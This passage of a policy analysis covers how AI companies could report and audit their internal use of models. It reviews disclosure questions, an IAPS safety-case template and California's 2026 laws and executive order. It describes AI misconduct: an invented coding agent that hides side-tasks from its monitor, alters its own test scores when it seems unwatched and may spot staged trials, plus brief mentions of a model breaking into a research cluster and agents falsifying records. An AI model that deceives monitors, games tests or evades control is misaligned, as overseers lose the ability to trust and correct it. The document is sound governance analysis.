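California requires a summary of internal-use risk but does not specify what goes in it. Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen example questions, in four categories, about any model a company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research. Companies would publish outline answers and give regulators and evaluators more detailed ones in confidence.

To disclose capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models relate to its products, how they score on a few public benchmarks of AI research, and where they are much stronger than anything on sale. It would also report how much of the computing it uses to run models internally goes to those doing privileged work. Outsiders could then see a jump in hacking ability before release. If they knew that an internal model was a variant of a public one, they could also guess what safety training it had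 received.

Charnock and colleagues would limit what rivals could learn from this by giving regulators the information about model families first, publishing it after a short delay, and replacing raw computing figures with normalised ones. Benchmarks are the weakest part of this category, because they warned in April that the suggested tests might be close to saturation. A plain description of what the internal model can do that the public one cannot will probably stay useful longer.

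Questions about usage cover which tasks the models do, whether they typically work for minutes or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The answers would show how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed. They could also reveal a company's methods to competitors, so Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only broad categories of work and giving evaluators the details.

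The review figure could be the most informative number on the list, but only if companies define it in the same way. Google DeepMind has said that a person steered or contributed to 88% of code changes, but this does not show that anyone checked the finished code. Charnock and colleagues also ask how the review works, because a person reading every line and an AI model scanning for obvious errors could both count as review.

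Companies would describe their safety mitigations, including monitoring, logging and approval rules, and explain how they had tried to defeat these measures. They would also report how their models score on tests for misbehaviour and on tests of whether monitors can follow the models' reasoning. Experts could use this information to find weaknesses. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

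A detailed account of the defences would also help attackers, so Charnock and colleagues separate alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch misbehaviour. Companies can usually describe the training publicly without exposing a weakness. Companies would send details of the safeguards to evaluators through the secure channels that auditors already use.

The remaining questions are about governance, specifically who can use internal models, what uses the company forbids, how staff report problems and how often managers revise the rules. A list of forbidden uses would show, for example, whether a company had considered that a model might change its own weights. The main risk of disclosure to the company is embarrassment, which confidential reviews would reduce. Another risk is that companies may use a competitor's weaker rules to excuse their own. The paper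 offers no specific remedy for that, though it predicts that some companies will compete to look the most responsible.

Charnock and colleagues propose starting with four of their fifteen questions, because companies may resist answering them all. The four cover what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They argue that answering would take little extra work, because companies already publish much of this information or may have to provide it under European rules or their own policies. Outsiders would therefore learn less from the first three answers. The fourth would be new information, and an auditor could check it against the company's code records. The paper suggests that this figure may belong in private filings.

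They also considered asking how many internal deployments were running, how long each had lasted and how long the models' tasks were, but gave these questions a lower priority. That seems a mistake, at least for deployment dates. The date when most staff first got access to a model takes one line to report and is hard to present misleadingly. With it, California officials would have learned in March that Anthropic was already relying on an unannounced model.

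The paper proposes that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. It proposes a standalone report rather than an extra section in a system card, because companies write system cards only when they release a model.

Charnock and colleagues admit that a report may be hard to verify, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because the written record could later be used against them. This argument probably holds for outright lies, but it is less reassuring about selective wording, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

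The paper does not estimate the staff time required. According to the paper, most of the work would probably come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. A company that finds this difficult has a problem it ought to know about. OpenAI had such a problem in July, when its staff overlooked a version of the prototype that was still running.

### A risk report on one coding agent

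Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose that companies write a safety case whenever they start using a substantially riskier model in-house. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It would have to address both the threat that the model does harm on its own initiative and the threat that an employee misuses it, steals it or tampers with it. For each threat, the company would assess means, motive and opportunity.

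Suppose a developer trains one of its released models further on its own codebase and gives the resulting coding agent to 600 staff. The agent fixes bugs and runs experiments overnight. Twenty researchers can use a helpful-only version that refuses nothing. The agent falls within the IAPS scheme because it is riskier than anything the company sells. A shortened version of the report might look like this, with invented figures:

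| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misbehaves | Solves 70% of real tasks from the company's codebase; sometimes hides a side-task from the monitor | Altered its own test scores in 2 of 500 staged trials where it seemed to be unwatched | Cannot edit training code; a person approves every change; the monitor caught 19 of 20 planted sabotage attempts |
| An employee misuses it | Gives more help with a cyberattack than the best public model | Background checks on staff with access to the weights; three security violations this quarter | Eight people can copy the weights, and each copy needs a second person's approval; the company logs all sessions |

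The company can't argue that the agent lacks the means to do harm. The evidence on motive is encouraging but not conclusive, because the agent may have recognised the staged trials as tests. IAPS wants each report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, so the company would have to disclose that possibility. Its case therefore rests mostly on the approvals and the monitor, which limit the agent's opportunity to do harm.

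A monitor that misses 15% of attempts would still catch at least 19 of 20 about one time in six. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 weekly sessions, somebody would have to review 500 false alarms a week. IAPS asks for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and for a technical annex detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

In February the company lets the agent make small changes to training code without approval, which removes one of the two main supports for the argument. The IAPS scheme would require the company to send the regulator an updated case within 14 days, while SB 53 would let it wait until its next scheduled summary. From the updated case, the regulator would learn that the company had dropped this approval requirement and that its earlier argument had depended on it.

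The company would still decide whether a change had weakened its case. IAPS says that a minor change, such as adding a single tool, does not by itself require a new report, and it relies on quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up. The regulator could not check the most important claim directly from the document alone, but an outside evaluator could do so by planting new sabotage attempts and counting how many the monitor caught.

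IAPS would put the row on employees in a separate confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use it to plan a theft. The proposal limits the work of reporting by matching the length of each report to the increase in risk. A company would repeat expensive studies, such as controlled trials of whether a model helps people make weapons, only after a significant advance. If little had changed, the quarterly report could mostly restate the previous one.

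The scheme has two weaknesses. First, the company has to show only that the internal model does not add meaningfully to the risk from AI that is already public, so the standard becomes easier to meet if public models become more dangerous. Second, the scheme mostly leaves out theft by outsiders, because an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. Even if so, a thief would gain more from the stronger internal model, so officials reading such a report would still need separate information about the company's defences against theft.

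IAPS at least makes clear which part of the argument a company is relying on, and it expects that part to change. Arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm will fail first as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity will hold only while companies keep testing their controls. Eventually, companies will depend mainly on showing that their models lack the motive, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

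### When the duty should begin

Under both proposals, the company decides when its use of a model has begun or changed enough to report. Kwon and Casper compare two ways to limit that discretion.

The first proposal would base the reporting duty on what a system does. A company would have to report when a system did consequential work that the company relied on, had access to sensitive infrastructure or ran with reduced safeguards. It could not avoid the duty by calling the work research. But regulators would depend mainly on the company to learn what the system did.

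The second is to set a threshold for cumulative inference compute, the total computing a company has used to run a system. The duty would begin once the total passed the threshold, whatever the company called the activity. Kwon and Casper think this would be harder to game and would limit how exposed a model could become to theft or tampering before the rules applied. But they concede that such a threshold may not track risk. An agent that manages passwords might use too little computing to reach it, while a model writing millions of harmless practice questions would soon exceed it.

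A compute limit could also cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, because tests use as much computer power and time as ordinary work.

An auditor could compare a company's usage records with the number of chips it has and how long they ran. The rules would have to prevent a company from resetting the count by retraining a model slightly and renaming it. California dealt with a similar problem by counting later fine-tuning towards its training threshold. The best arrangement would probably use the amount of computing to determine which systems a company must report, with the detail required for each depending on what it does.

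Kwon and Casper also discuss triggers based on abilities, such as sophisticated deception. These would be better targeted, but a company could train a model to do well on the official test without making it safer. Continuous oversight, with permanent logs of every modification and regular visits by inspectors, would suit models that change daily, but it is the most expensive option and needs officials who can understand what they see.

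None of these rules would work without penalties. The paper suggests fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until a company shows that its internal use complies. The ban could put strong pressure on a company with customers waiting, but would not affect one that never intended to sell. Officials would also have to discover the violation first, and Kwon and Casper expect them to depend on whistleblowers for that.

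### What California did in 2026

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

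That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would not cover the other model's break-in at OpenAI's research cluster or the agents' falsified records, because no outside company was the victim. California would therefore learn of the incidents that outsiders are most likely to discover themselves. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's own controls. These protections might prevent internal incidents, but they would not require anyone to report them.

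Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had criticised OpenAI's earlier conduct over the bill, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, so it helped to hear it from OpenAI. The request came in the last days of the legislative session. Four weeks later Governor Newsom asked officials to study a wider definition of reportable incidents, which suggests that legislators had not adopted OpenAI's definition.

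California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on AI auditors by 11 September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 allows the state to certify independent verification organisations, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

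Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. SB 813 instead offers companies an incentive. If somebody sues over harm from AI, a court can treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This incentive is weaker for internal use, which seldom harms anyone able to sue. AB 1405, which takes effect in 2029, may make auditors more trustworthy, but it gives them no right to enter a laboratory.

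Newsom's order of 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), tells the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. It also sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for what appears to be the preparatory work on the auditor register. The order imposes no new duties on companies. It asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on whether four changes to the law would be feasible and effective:

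- Large developers would have verification organisations stationed in their laboratories to carry out periodic audits.
- Independent organisations would verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies have to file.
- Developers would build a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a verification organisation would regularly check that it worked.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover a range of loss-of-control events, including the recent ones.

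LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

The second change matters most for internal use. If it covered the confidential summaries, somebody outside the company would for the first time have a duty to compare a summary with the assessment behind it. That would make the summaries, which California already collects, much more useful, with little extra burden on a company that had written its summary honestly. The order is less strict than it sounds, though, because the verification organisations would decide which standards were adequate.

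Stationing auditors inside companies would reveal more. An auditor who was there in February could notice that a coding agent no longer needed approval, without waiting for the company to decide the change was worth reporting. The auditor could also interview the engineers who asked for it. But the order does not specify who would pay these auditors or whether they would have to report their findings to the state. If they reported only to the company, outsiders would learn very little.

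The state published the recommendations on 18 November. The agency had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. According to the Governor of California, the state itself should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The report recommends more incident reporting, transparency about AI that automates AI research, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

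SB 53 uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party. If a new bill covered training, development and deployment but kept that definition, a company could argue that a finished model used only by its staff was no longer in training or development and had never been deployed. Legislators could prevent this by naming internal use explicitly.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislation may still be slow by the industry's standards. Moses explains that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. An urgency clause would bring it into force sooner but needs a two-thirds vote.

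### Leaks to rivals and foreign states

Every outsider who sees a company's records is another person a rival might hire or a foreign intelligence service might target. METR's two security near-misses show that evaluators are worth targeting. Kwon and Casper think competition already discourages companies from protecting their internal models properly, so auditors would not be the only security risk.

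*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-off between access and security. Auditors who can see technical material give more reliable assurance but create a greater security risk. To reduce that risk, the paper's options include giving auditors different levels of access, keeping sensitive material in controlled "clean rooms", and limiting how much auditors can see and for how long. A company could also use its own audit staff, who report to its board. That would expose fewer secrets, but outsiders would have more reason to doubt the auditors' independence.

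Having a small team work on the company's premises would create less risk than sending copies of sensitive documents to several governments. Much of what auditors need to check is also less secret than the company's research. They can count how many people have access to the weights, or how many code changes a human reviewed, without learning how the model works.

### The burden on companies

Gomez and colleagues note that frequent audits slow down safety teams as well as developers. The people who would answer an auditor's questions about monitoring are often the people who run it, so a badly designed rule could weaken supervision of the models. But infrequent audits quickly go out of date. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would happen roughly once every three models.

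The best way to limit the reporting burden is the IAPS approach of making reports longer only when the risk has risen. Delaney and colleagues also designed their template to satisfy California, New York and the European Union, so that a company could write one report instead of three. A large developer could easily manage this. The work would be harder to justify for a smaller company, but SB 53's revenue test already exempts smaller companies from filing summaries.

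### Inexperienced auditors

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but legislators are still learning about auditing and its pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An audit by somebody who doesn't know what to look for could be worse than none, because it would reassure people without good reason. Under SB 813, such an audit could also help the audited company in court.

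Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit, which differ in how much scarce expertise they need. Audits of a model's behaviour need scarce specialists, go out of date fastest and may be impractical for a model that is changing rapidly before release. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and monitoring, can use ordinary computer-security skills. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a risky use, need the least specialised knowledge.

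Many of the urgent questions about internal use concern systems and governance. In the coding agent example, an experienced security auditor could determine whether only eight people could copy the weights and whether anyone had read the monitor's alerts, but judging the staged trials would take a specialist. California could therefore begin with mandatory checks of access, approvals and logs while it certifies specialists for work such as judging trials.

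### Federal resistance

StateScoop reported in the spring that federal policy has discouraged state rules on AI in favour of a national framework. Moses says that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others, and expects any binding safety requirement to meet federal opposition. Because of this uncertainty, a company may put off building a reporting system that a court or Congress could soon make unnecessary.

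OpenAI argues that states can help produce a national standard by passing compatible laws while Congress is deadlocked, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also argue that California's experience can provide evidence for a federal law. One national rule would be simpler for companies and would cover developers outside California, but the prospect of one is a poor reason to collect no information in the meantime.

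Some of the improvements do not need a new law. Cal OES could recommend the IAPS template on its filing page, and companies could adopt it voluntarily. New York's new office could require something like it.
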